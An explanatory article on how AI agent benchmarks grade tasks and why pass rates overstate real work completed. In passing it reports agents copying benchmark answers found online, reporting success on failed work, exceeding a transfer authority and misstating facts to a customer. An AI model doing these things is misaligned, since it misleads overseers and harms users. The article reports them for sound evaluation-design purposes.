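# Benchmark pass rates and the completion of real tasks by AI agents

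## What does it mean for an AI agent to pass a benchmark task?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action through a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next action, until it stops or reaches a limit. Researchers and developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for judging each attempt. The public usually sees the result as one percentage, such as "solves 60% of the tasks" or "scores 60%". Those two phrases can describe quite different performances, and an employer cannot learn from either whether the agent's work would be usable.

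A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that turns this text into action. It supplies the instructions, runs the commands that the model writes, and feeds the output back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" therefore means evaluating a model and a harness together. The task environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a folder of code, a web shop or a customer database. The research organisation Epoch AI describes one set-up on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*. The model works inside a bare Linux container with no network access. It has a tool for running commands, two for editing files, and a running count of how much text it may still read and write. Epoch AI also deletes the part of the project's history that postdates the task, because that part contains the human solution.

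The trajectory is the full record of an attempt, made up of messages, tool calls and results. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step example in which an agent opens the file that a bug report mentions, corrects a comparison operator, and runs the tests. The last component is the grader, the script, model or person that decides the result. A grader can look at the trajectory, at the state the agent leaves behind, or at both. The choice matters because an agent can end its trajectory with the message that it has booked a flight while the airline's database holds no reservation.

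### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, draws its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers develop software in public. Users there report bugs as "issues", and programmers propose changes as "pull requests", which a project's maintainers merge if they accept them. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that had been merged, resolved an issue, and changed the project's tests. They kept a candidate only if the software installed properly and at least one test failed without the human fix and passed with it. They also dropped tasks whose tests relied on functions introduced by the fix, since nobody attempting the task could guess their names. That left 2,294 tasks. To produce a cleaner set, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of them for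 vague issues and unfair tests (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

One of the original tasks concerns Requests, a Python library for communicating with web servers. A user reports that the line `method = builtin_str(method)` converts the value `b'GET'`, a string of raw bytes, into text that includes the `b` and the quotation marks. Servers do not recognise this text as a command and return "404 Not Found". The user is unsure whether the bug is in Requests or in another library that calls it. The agent gets only this issue text and the repository as it stood before the human fix.

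*SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced a harness of that name, reproduces GPT-4 Turbo's whole trajectory on the task, which is ten commands long. The agent looks for the file `sessions.py`, finds two copies, one of them left over from building the software, and opens the other. The harness shows only 100 lines at a time, so the agent searches for `builtin_str` and jumps to line 428. It inserts a check there that decodes raw bytes into ordinary text before the old line runs. It then writes a short script that sends a request with `b'GET'`, runs it, gets "200 OK", deletes the script and submits a patch, which is a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The patch adds three lines, one of them a comment.

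The agent's procedure had a small flaw. The harness's instructions recommend reproducing a bug before fixing it, and the agent said in its first message that it would, but it wrote its script only after the edit. It never saw the script fail, so the "200 OK" is weaker evidence than it looks, though this doesn't affect the grade.

To grade a patch, a program restores the original repository, adds the tests from the human pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The agent has seen neither the tests nor the human patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check the reported problem. They can be as small as one assertion. In a task from the algebra library SymPy, a function crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the test OpenAI shows checks only that the function now returns the right expression. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before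 and after the human fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues count a task as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. The Requests patch passed every test and earned the task's one point.

A pass/fail score does not show how a patch failed. In an appendix, Jimenez and colleagues distinguish five ways for a patch to apply cleanly and still fail. It may fix the issue but break older behaviour, fix part of the issue, fix part and break something, change nothing that the tests can detect, or fix nothing and do damage. All five score zero. In a task from the documentation generator Sphinx, a model found the right function but rewrote it as though a configuration setting were always on. A test with the setting off failed, so a nearly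 right patch scored the same as an empty one. The agent usually cannot tell whether its patch has succeeded. When Anthropic ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the model often finished as if it had succeeded, but the hidden tests then failed. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes a similar problem for developers who build harnesses, who see a benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why.

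### What different graders can see

The simplest grader compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. This method suits BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check once found. Answer matching is inexpensive and gives the same result every time, though a strict match can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. It also doesn't check how the agent found the answer. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts across nine benchmarks and used language models to help read logs from four of them. They found that some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and copied the answer.

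Test scripts, such as those in SWE-bench, run the agent's work and check how it behaves. Unlike answer matching, they leave the agent free to solve the problem in its own way, but they check only the behaviour that somebody wrote a test for. *SWE-agent* includes a second successful trajectory, on the code checker Pylint, in which the agent changed a search pattern differently from the human programmer. The patch passed, but the paper notes that it may have side effects that the existing tests do not capture.

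When the task is to change something in the world, a grader can check the final state. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser, checks the shop's records to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page alone is weak evidence. This method only catches errors that the designer thought to check for. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would matter a great deal to a customer but would pass a check that only looks for the reservation. A state check can also reject a good solution that the designer didn't expect. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

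Some qualities of an agent's work, such as its tone, aren't recorded in a database. To grade these, benchmark designers write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a person or a language model (an "LLM judge") decide which ones the work meets. Anthropic sketches a customer-support task in which the judge must decide whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly, and based its reply on the refund policy it had looked up. A judge can assess tone and clarity, and can accept many different good answers. But it can also give different verdicts on the same work from one run to the next, so its users have to calibrate it against human experts, who are slow and expensive. A judge that reads only the conversation also can't verify that the refund went through, so many designs combine a rubric with a state check.

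The remaining method is to compare the agent's work with a human's. *SWE-agent* does this informally for the Requests patch. The human programmer had replaced the faulty call with `to_native_string`, an existing Requests function that does the same job as the agent's new lines. The agent's version works, but it duplicates existing code, which could make the library harder to maintain. No test would have revealed the duplication. However, a comparison can only show which piece of work is better, not whether either is good enough.

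### Two scores from the same results

When a task has several criteria, benchmark designers must decide how to combine them. Suppose an agent handles three refund requests, and a grader checks four criteria for each.

| Request | Identity verified | Right amount refunded | Ticket closed | Confirmation sent | Criteria met | Full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 | yes |
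| B | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 of 4 | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 of 4 | no |

The criterion score is the average share of a task's criteria that the agent meets, which here is (100% + 75% + 75%) / 3, or 83%. The full-pass rate is the share of attempts in which the agent meets every required criterion, which here is one in three, or 33%. The full-pass rate is lower because missing one required criterion fails the whole attempt. A press release could truthfully report either figure for the same work.

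SWE-bench's headline figure, the resolve rate, is a full-pass rate. This choice matters because on a task with the median numbers of tests, one fail-to-pass and 51 pass-to-pass, an agent that submits no changes would still pass 51 of the 52 tests and get a criterion score of 98%.

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that pass. With one attempt per task it equals the full-pass rate, 33% in the table. Agents vary from run to run, however, so careful evaluators repeat the tasks and average. If a second run passed requests A and C, pass@1 over the six attempts would be 50%. (Related measures count a task as passed if any of several attempts succeeds, or only if all of them do.)

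Neither score is the same as the acceptance standard, which is what the person who needs the work would require before using, merging or paying for it. That standard can be stricter or more lenient than a full pass, depending on the task. Requests B and C have identical scores, but a shop manager might send the missing confirmation for C and regard the job as done, while B is more serious because a customer received the wrong sum. Request A could still be unacceptable if the agent was rude to the customer, because no criterion covers rudeness.

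### From a pass rate to a claim about work

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year, by Anthropic's account. It is tempting to read such figures as shares of a job. But what would take us from "this agent passes 60% of the tasks" to "this agent can do 60% of such work"? At least five assumptions:

1. The verdicts are right. Work that passes really does what the task required, and work that fails really does not. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed".
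2. A full pass meets the acceptance standard. For code, this means that maintainers would merge what the tests let through.
3. The benchmark's tasks resemble the work in question.
4. The agent works under the same conditions in both places, with the same harness, the same information and as many attempts.
5. Each task counts for as much in the job as it does in the score.

The assumption that benchmark tasks resemble real ones is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Screening removed unclear issues, whereas requests at work are often vague. The code is also public, so models have probably been trained on it, whereas they will not have been trained on a company's private code.

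A pass rate gives short and long tasks equal weight. According to Brand and Denain, the people who screened the tasks estimated that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Suppose that these two groups average 10 and 40 minutes, and that the remaining 9% average two and a half hours. An agent that passes the quickest 60 tasks out of 100 would then score 60% but do only 1,230 of the 3,820 minutes of work, or about a third, even if every task was graded correctly.

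## How do benchmarks score shell commands and other tool use?

The harness gives the model a list of tools in its instructions, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model calls a tool by writing a short structured message. To cancel an order in a web shop, for example, it might call the function `cancel_order` with the argument `order_id: 4417`. To use the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer, it names the shell tool and supplies a command, such as `rm notes.tmp`, which deletes a file. A current benchmark task involves tens or hundreds of such calls, according to *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026).

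Shell commands are harder to check than calls to a tool like `cancel_order`, which does one thing and whose requests the shop's system can log, because a shell command can do almost anything. If an agent writes a script and then runs `python clean.py`, the trajectory contains that command but doesn't show which files the script changed. To find those, a grader has to work through the script or inspect the disk afterwards.

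### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of shell work, is a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute. Each task has a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off virtual computer with the files and software the task needs), a human-written reference solution, and a set of tests called the verifier. According to Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, the tests check the final state of the container, not the commands that produced it. Shaw (2026), *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, lists tasks well beyond programming, including `medical-claims-processing`, `freecad-impeller`, `lean-midpoint-proof` and `music-harmony`.

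A final-state test can be quite elaborate. One contributor wrote a task in which the agent had to install Windows on a virtual machine. The test searched the virtual disk for the digital fingerprints of 12 Windows files and compared a screenshot with pictures of the login screen. It also looked for an account picture that exists only if the setup scripts have run, so the final state gave evidence about the process too. (The task took too long to run and never entered the official set.)

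In version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team put the agent and the verifier in separate containers. When the agent stops, the software copies the work to be graded, such as a database snapshot, a technical drawing or a compiled program, into the verifier's container. This prevents many of the ways an agent could tamper with its own grade. But the verifier can examine only what is copied, so the tests may miss damage the agent did elsewhere.

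Benchmark developers need to test the verifier that scores a task before they use the task. In a pipeline Snorkel AI describes, the reference solution must score 1.0 and an agent that does nothing must score 0.0. These two checks catch a verifier that rejects good work outright or passes an untouched container, but they don't show how it scores work that is nearly right. So reviewers also read trajectories from trial runs to make sure agents fail because the task is hard, not because the instruction is unclear.

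Some tasks still contain mistakes. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes one whose instruction asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, while the tests expected another dialect, Spark SQL. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Agents scored up to 12 percentage points higher on the repaired version, 2.1, but their ranking barely changed.

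By October 2026 the best score on version 2.1 was 87.64%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which left little room to tell strong models apart. Version 3.0 had already replaced it in July with 74 harder tasks, of which the best agent passed 34.4%. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents eight hours per task. The team set the time and computing limits using a method from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), so that agents would rarely fail for lack of time or computing resources. The highest scores on 4.0 in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* are 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between first and third place is only about two of the 66 tasks. Scores also vary from run to run, so the order at the top may not be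 reliable. Snorkel AI reports a margin for this variation on its own leaderboard.

The rise from 34% to 67% reflects newer models, longer time limits and a changed set of tasks, and the headline scores don't separate these causes. The team's version numbers do indicate when the benchmark has changed. A change in the first digit means agents must run again, while a change in the second means only the verifiers have changed and the stored work needs regrading. The Terminal-Bench instructions now specify version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 and updated verifiers.

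Terminal-Bench awards the point based only on the final state, but its team also has to check the trajectory. The tasks are public and the agents have internet access, so some agents found solutions online. A pass obtained this way doesn't measure skill. The team therefore requires trajectories for all passing attempts on the 2.0 leaderboard. A reviewing agent checks them, and an attempt that exploited a loophole scores zero.

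### Three agents clean up a file

Suppose a folder holds a mailing list, `emails.txt`, and a list of people who have asked not to receive mail, `emails_optout.txt`. The task is to remove duplicate addresses from `emails.txt`. The reference solution sorts the addresses, removes the duplicates, and writes the result to a temporary file. It then copies that file over the original and deletes the temporary file by name.

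One agent removes all the duplicate addresses with a single command, `sort -u emails.txt -o emails.txt`. Another follows the reference solution until the last step, where it deletes its temporary file, `emails_tmp.txt`, with `rm emails_*.txt`. The asterisk matches any text, so the command also deletes the opt-out list. A third agent leaves both files as they should be, but it removes the duplicates by uploading every address to a public website.

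| Grader | Single command | Opt-out list deleted | Addresses uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks `emails.txt` only | pass | pass | pass |
| Requires the reference commands | fail | fail | fail |
| Compares the whole folder | pass | fail | pass |
| Audits the trajectory and the folder | pass | fail | fail |

An employer would presumably accept only the single-command solution, which uses `sort -u`. A check of `emails.txt` alone passes all three agents. Matching against the reference commands rejects the two bad attempts but also the good one, because whoever wrote the reference did not think of `sort -u`. A more lenient grader that looked only for the sorting and copying steps would pass the agent that destroyed the opt-out list and fail the agent with the correct solution.

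Comparing the whole folder before and after the run reveals the deletion, whatever command caused it, but not the upload, which changed no files. To detect the upload, a grader needs to examine the trajectory carefully. Even a full audit of the trajectory works better with a record of the files before and after, because `rm emails_*.txt` looks like ordinary tidying to anyone who doesn't know what else was in the folder.

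### Comparing whole databases

Function calls in a simulated business are easier to grade this way than shell commands, because the task's entire environment is a database. *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) relies on this to test agents that serve the customers of a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and functions for looking up and changing records.

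For each task, the benchmark's creators listed the calls that a correct agent would make to change the database. The grader runs these calls on a fresh copy of the database and checks that the result is identical to the database the agent left behind, rather than looking for the calls in the agent's trajectory. Lookups don't change the database, so the agent can make any number of them in any order, but a single unrequested cancellation fails the attempt. The grader also checks that the agent's replies contain any facts the customer needed, such as the size of a refund.

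Requiring an identical database only makes sense if each request has exactly one right outcome, so the customers' instructions in *τ-bench* had to meet that condition. An agent that finds a better outcome fails, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it discovered a loophole in an airline's policy. The rule also misses anything that doesn't change the database. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit consent before changing an order, but an agent that skips this step and guesses correctly produces the same database as one that asked.

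AppWorld, by Trivedi, Khot and colleagues (2024), can accept more than one outcome as correct. Its agents write Python code to operate nine simulated everyday apps, such as shopping, payment and music apps. The grader identifies the database records that changed during the attempt and runs tests on those changes. Some tests require a particular change, while others fail the attempt if the agent changed anything the task did not call for, which the paper calls collateral damage. For a task such as repaying a flatmate, one test could require a payment of the right sum to the right person, with any message attached, and another could reject every other new payment. The person who writes the tests must still decide which incidental changes are harmless.

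Benchmarks for business software still use this approach. Artificial Analysis runs a version of EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow that grades workflows in eight business domains on the final state of the databases. The approach works less well for shell commands. Programs on an ordinary computer constantly write logs and temporary files, so a rule that nothing else may change would fail nearly every agent. A designer can protect particular files, such as the opt-out list, but only those they think of in advance.

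### Auditing the trajectory in Claw-Eval

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines state checks with a record of the agent's actions. Of its 300 tasks, 161 are mostly office workflows that use services such as email, scheduling and customer records. Another 101 involve video, images, documents or visual code, and 38 are consultations in which a simulated client reveals the important facts only if the agent asks good questions.

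The benchmark collects evidence from three places. The first is the trajectory, which the software stores where the agent can't reach it. The second is the logs kept by simulated services outside the agent's container, which record the requests those services receive. If an agent says it sent an email, the grader can look for the request in the email service's log. The third is a snapshot of the files and other results that exist after the agent has stopped. The reference answers and grading scripts enter the container only at that point.

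Ye and colleagues divided the tasks into 2,159 rubric items, or about seven per task. Exact rules decide some of them, such as whether the agent called a function with the right arguments or took a forbidden action. An LLM judge decides the open-ended ones, such as the quality of a text, and agreed exactly with human graders on 95% of a sample of 300. The results feed into a formula:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

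Completion is the weighted result on the task's own criteria. Robustness is the share of tools hit by an artificial error that later worked again for the agent. The safety score multiplies everything else, so an agent cannot make up for a serious violation by doing the rest of the job well. An agent with 0.9 for completion and 0.5 for robustness scores 0.82 if its safety score is 1, and 0 if its safety score is 0.

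An attempt passes in Claw-Eval if it scores at least 0.75. The main experiment had no artificial errors, so the formula set robustness to 1, which adds 0.2 to a safe agent's score. The agent then needs a completion score of only about 0.69 to pass, so it can miss nearly a third of the weighted criteria.

Ye and colleagues measured how much the extra evidence helped by comparing their grader with a single LLM judge on more than 2,000 trajectories from five models. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their grader had found (44%) and 15 of the 118 robustness failures (13%). Two people reviewed each disputed case without knowing which grader had flagged it, and upheld all 12 safety violations and 13 of the 15 robustness failures.

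The 44% is the share of violations missed by a judge that was given more than the outcome. Although the paper calls this judge "trajectory-opaque", it had the whole conversation, including every tool call, and the source code of the full grader. It lacked only the service logs and the final snapshot, so it had some of the evidence. Ye and colleagues report that it could not reliably match a call's arguments against an exact rule, and that it sometimes rationalised what the agent had done. A grader given only the outcome would have had less evidence, but the experiment did not include one, so the 44% does not measure what outcome-only grading misses.

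The figure is also imprecise. With 27 violations, the data are compatible with a miss rate between about 28% and 63%, and the only judge was Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small model. The count also excludes violations that both graders overlooked. Still, the result is a good reason to check forbidden actions with ordinary code where a precise rule exists, and to keep LLM judges for questions such as tone.

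Ye and colleagues also tested agents with unreliable tools by making up to 60% of calls to the simulated services fail at random. Of these failures, 70% were error messages and the rest were delays of two to four seconds. Each of three models attempted each workflow task three times. The share of tasks that a model passed at least once (pass@3) hardly changed, but the share that it passed all three times (pass^3) fell by as much as 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, with its pass^3 falling from 70.8% without errors to 56.5% at the highest error rate. A benchmark whose tools always work would not have revealed this weakness, even if it audited the trajectories closely.

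### Correct calls and completed tasks

The error experiment also shows that an agent can complete a task even when some of its calls fail. Six calls in ten hit an error or a delay, so the trajectories must have included many failed requests, yet the models could usually complete a task at least once. Competent people also make mistakes as they work. A programmer who opens the wrong file, notices and opens the right one has lost a few seconds. A grader that deducts points for every departure from a reference sequence penalises agents for recovering from mistakes, which is an ability their users need.

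Correct calls do not guarantee a completed task. If an agent is asked to remove duplicates from `emails.txt`, the command `sort -u emails.txt` runs without an error but only prints the deduplicated list on the screen. The file keeps its duplicates unless the agent adds `-o emails.txt`. In a customer-service task, every call might be valid and successful but concern the wrong customer's order. An agent can also complete the first four steps of a five-step job correctly and then stop. A score that counts valid calls would rate all of these agents highly.

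These examples favour grading the outcome, which I think is by far the best way to tell whether the work got done. But a score based only on the outcome misses everything the user cares about that isn't in the final state, including whether the agent asked for consent, kept private data private, and solved the problem instead of copying the answer. It also hides differences in effort. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 passed nearly the same share of attempts (34.4% and 33.8%), but the Terminal-Bench team found that GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions, used about half as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and cost about 40% less.

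Trajectories can also help explain failures. In Claw-Eval's consultations, how consistently a model passed correlated strongly with the quality of its questions (0.87) but hardly at all with the number of rounds of conversation (0.07). This fits the design of the tasks, in which the client withholds important facts. But the score for a consultation already includes credit for gathering information well, which probably explains part of the stronger correlation.

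A benchmark can score how an agent works without prescribing each step. A rule such as "never send customers' addresses outside the company" lets an agent remove duplicates with any command, and a program can check the service logs for violations. But somebody must write the rule beforehand. Claw-Eval's graders could look for forbidden messages and exposed passwords because the tasks' designers had identified those dangers, whereas an agent at work can do damage that nobody had thought to forbid.

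## Why can an agent meet most criteria and still not complete the task?

An agent that meets 90% of its criteria may complete anywhere from none to 90% of its tasks. Suppose it attempts 100 tasks with ten criteria each and misses 100 of the 1,000 criteria. If it misses one criterion in every task, its full-pass rate is zero. If all the misses fall in the same ten tasks, it completes the other 90.

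The general limits come from the same counting. Let K be the number of criteria per task and c the criterion score, so that the agent misses K(1 − c) criteria per task on average. A failed task contains at least one miss, so the share of tasks that fail can't exceed the average number of misses per task. A failed task also contains at most K misses, so the share that fail must be at least K(1 − c) divided by K, which is 1 − c. For the tasks that pass, this gives the range:

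max(0, 1 − K(1 − c)) ≤ full-pass rate ≤ c

The three refund requests described earlier are at the bottom of this range. With four criteria per request and a criterion score of 83%, the lowest possible full-pass rate is 33%. The agent got 33% because its two misses fell on different requests. If it had made both mistakes on request B, it would have completed two of the three requests with the same criterion score.

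One case between these limits is that misses are independent, meaning that missing one criterion makes the agent no more likely to miss another. If the agent also has the same chance c of meeting each criterion, its chance of meeting all K criteria is c^K. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria therefore has a 35% chance of meeting them all. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to meet about 99% of the criteria, or 99.7% if each task had 33 criteria.

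### How misses cluster

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents follow all of their instructions. These come from the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), policy files in the repository, notes from earlier sessions, guides to particular procedures ("skills") and tool definitions. The benchmark has 217 tasks with about 33 checks each, and three LLM judges decide each check from the trajectory. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight models tested, met 85.6% of the checks but met every check in only 28.1% of tasks. The other seven models met 80% to 84% of the checks and met every check in 10% to 18% of tasks.

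The gap between checks met and tasks completed would be even larger if misses were independent. An agent that met each check 85.6% of the time would then meet all 33 in about 0.6% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 met all of them more than 40 times as often, so its misses must have clustered in some tasks. In the tasks it failed, it met about 80% of the checks, so it typically missed six or seven.

Part of the reason is that some tasks are harder than others. A single mistake can also make an agent miss several checks. When an OctoBench task involves a skill, the checklist always covers whether the agent used a skill, chose the right one and followed the procedure. An agent that never opens the skill's guide misses all three. In the Claude Code harness, the model MiniMax-M2.1 met 96% of the checks drawn from repository policy files but only 22% of those drawn from skills.

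Clustering is mostly good for the user because it leaves fewer tasks to repair. More than a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's tasks needed no repair, whereas nearly every task would have needed some if the misses had been spread evenly. But the failed tasks were further from completion than the overall 85.6% suggests. If the failures are confined to a recognisable kind of task, such as those that need a skill, the user can give that work to someone else or check it more closely. If the agent just had some bad runs, a second attempt may help. A user who can't tell which tasks failed still has to check them all.

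Four other benchmarks show the same pattern. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) gives agents errands on a simulated iPhone whose 26 apps hold one fictional user's messages, bank records and travel bookings. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) has 82 tasks that a research intern might get, such as auditing an experiment. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents build 3D scenes in the program Blender from written briefs, pictures and videos. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. The table shows the agent with the highest full-pass rate on each benchmark and compares that rate with the one we would expect if missing one criterion did not affect the chance of missing another.

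| Benchmark | Model | Criteria per task | Criterion score | Full-pass rate if misses were independent | Actual full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 39.5% | 2% | 24.0% |
| Act As a Real Researcher | Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 89.7% | 52% | 68.3% |
| iOSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 81% | 17% | 52% |
| BlenderWorld | GPT-6 Astra | 12 | 87.3% | 20% | 42.2% |
| OctoBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 28.1% |

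The estimates for independent misses are rough because they are calculated as if every task on a benchmark had the average number of criteria and the same difficulty. Still, the actual rate is well above the estimate in every row. A criterion score alone is also a poor guide to the full-pass rate. The criterion scores on BlenderWorld and *Act As a Real Researcher* are within three points of each other, but the full-pass rates are 26 points apart, at least partly because a BlenderWorld task has twice as many criteria.

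On iOSWorld, running out of steps probably explains much of the clustering. Agents had 50 steps per task, and half of the stronger models' failures came from using them all. An agent that stops halfway through a task misses every criterion for the second half. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had to order a meal and then post a message to colleagues. Working from screenshots alone, it got stuck on a small button at the checkout and never opened the messaging app, so it met only a fifth of the criteria.

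Many failures are much closer to success. GPT-6 Astra fully passed 94 of the 223 BlenderWorld tasks and missed just one criterion on another 64, which is half of everything it failed. Wang and colleagues describe their agents' failures in similar terms, as tripping on a single test, but their figures suggest otherwise. Agents passed 52% to 66% of the tests in the tasks they failed. With a little over six tests per task, that is an average of two or three misses. Over 20 combinations of model and harness, the criterion score exceeded the full-pass rate by 19 to 36 points. (The paper's text puts the smallest gap at 21.7 points, but its table of results includes one of 19.1.)

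### Necessary, cosmetic and unwritten requirements

A criterion score usually counts every missed criterion equally, but the person who needs the work rarely would. In one task from Wang and colleagues, the agent reviews a scientific manuscript with fabricated data. The final digits of all the experimental results are identical, which a human reader would quickly notice. Only Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness spotted this, while most agents criticised smaller flaws. An editor could do without several of those smaller criticisms, but a review that misses fabricated data has failed at its main purpose.

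The necessary criterion can also be hard to see. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on work at two simulated banks. In one task, the agent had to divide $59,275 of assets among three business partners. The assets included $40,000 in cash and an unpaid debt of $275 owed by one of the partners. In 15 of their 16 attempts, agents running Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 valued the assets correctly and paid out exactly $40,000, but left the debt out when calculating the shares. One partner received $165 too much, and the others received $96.25 and $68.75 too little. These attempts would have scored high on a checklist that covered the valuation, the total and the paperwork, although all three payments were wrong.

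Other criteria are closer to cosmetic. In OctoBench, 79% of the checks concern format, style and policy, such as whether the agent avoided emoji, and only 12.5% concern whether it implemented the required code. On a task with this mix, an agent that met every other check but wrote none of that code would score 87.5%, which is more than Claude Opus 4.5 averaged. (Some of the policy checks are serious, since they include security rules.)

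Meeting a necessary criterion can also depend on a small difference in wording. In two attempts at another banking task, the agent told a customer about the bank's claim on a truck the customer had sold. In one attempt it said that the claim "is being released", and in the other that it "has been released". The agent had only requested the release, so the second statement was false, and the customer might have relied on it to promise the buyer a clear title.

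A list of criteria can leave out things the task needs. GPT-5.6 Sol had to build a scene in which a person lies on the grass with their shoes lined up with a distant tower. The agent required the alignment to be accurate to within a millionth but left the body floating above the grass, an error few clients would think to rule out in advance.

Fang and colleagues showed people pairs of scenes made from the same brief and asked which was better. The criterion scores matched the majority's judgment in 73% of 147 pairs, while general ratings of qualities such as realism and physical plausibility matched it in 80%. People evidently cared about things the criteria did not capture. Part of the difference may come from ties, however, because two scenes can easily get the same criterion score, and a tie counted as a disagreement unless the majority also called it a tie.

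iOSWorld offers a different way to test whether criteria are necessary. Jang and colleagues had an LLM judge give an overall verdict on each attempt as well as a verdict on each criterion. If many of the criteria were cosmetic, the judge should have passed plenty of attempts that missed one or two. It apparently didn't, because the share of attempts that met every criterion was within about two points of the overall pass rate. This suggests that most of the criteria were necessary, but the same model gave both kinds of verdict, so it could have made the same mistakes in both. Two similar percentages can also hide disagreements about individual tasks.

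### Weights, gates and must-haves

The simplest way to account for a criterion's importance is to weight it. In the refund example, requests B and C both scored 75%, although the wrong refund in B was the more serious mistake. If verifying the customer's identity and refunding the right amount each had a weight of 3, and the other two criteria each had a weight of 1, B would score 5/8, or 63%, and C would score 7/8, or 88%.

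Weights help only if designers use them to separate important criteria from minor ones. BlenderWorld gives major, secondary and detailed requirements weights of 3, 2 and 1, but 83% of its criteria have the top weight, so the weighted score must be close to an ordinary average. A weighted score also lets an agent make up for a serious error by doing well elsewhere. The 63% score for request B still suggests a fair amount of success, although the agent refunded the wrong sum.

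A gate prevents this by setting the whole score to zero if the agent misses a mandatory requirement. The safety score in Claw-Eval works in this way, and Rupawalla applied gates to every task in Bank-World. For the 25 tasks that an agent receives in a single message, it must reach the correct main decision and also carry out the required actions. The other 25 tasks involve a conversation with a simulated bank employee. Of 1,600 attempts, 812 scored zero, 658 got full marks and only 130 got something in between. These are the results for the single-message tasks, with 200 attempts per model:

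| Model | Zero | Partial | Full | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71 | 19 | 110 | 0.638 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95 | 28 | 77 | 0.513 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 112 | 4 | 84 | 0.438 |
| Grok 4.7 | 121 | 11 | 68 | 0.390 |

An agent that scores zero here may still have achieved something. In 574 of these 800 attempts the agent reached an acceptable decision, but in 173 of those 574 it did not complete the actions that the decision called for. Those 173 attempts might have been useful to a bank that wanted advice, but not to one that wanted the work done, which is the standard the gates apply.

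Gates also give minor and serious failures the same score. In one Bank-World attempt, Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. In five others, GPT-6.1 Sol made a loan payment that was correct to the cent but $20.47 lower than the amount it had approval for. All six attempts scored zero. A bank's managers would want to know which of these two mistakes an agent tends to make, even though the bank may well require payments to match their approvals exactly.

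Vidgen and colleagues took the more radical approach of leaving out cosmetic criteria. The experts who wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents listed only what is required for the work to count as complete, which came to about four criteria per task. In one task, an agent must report a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. It needs the implied share price from a valuation model and the earnings figure from a particular set of accounts, but it earns no credit for finding these inputs. Because every criterion is essential, a full pass means the work counts as complete, and the full-pass rate is the benchmark's headline score.

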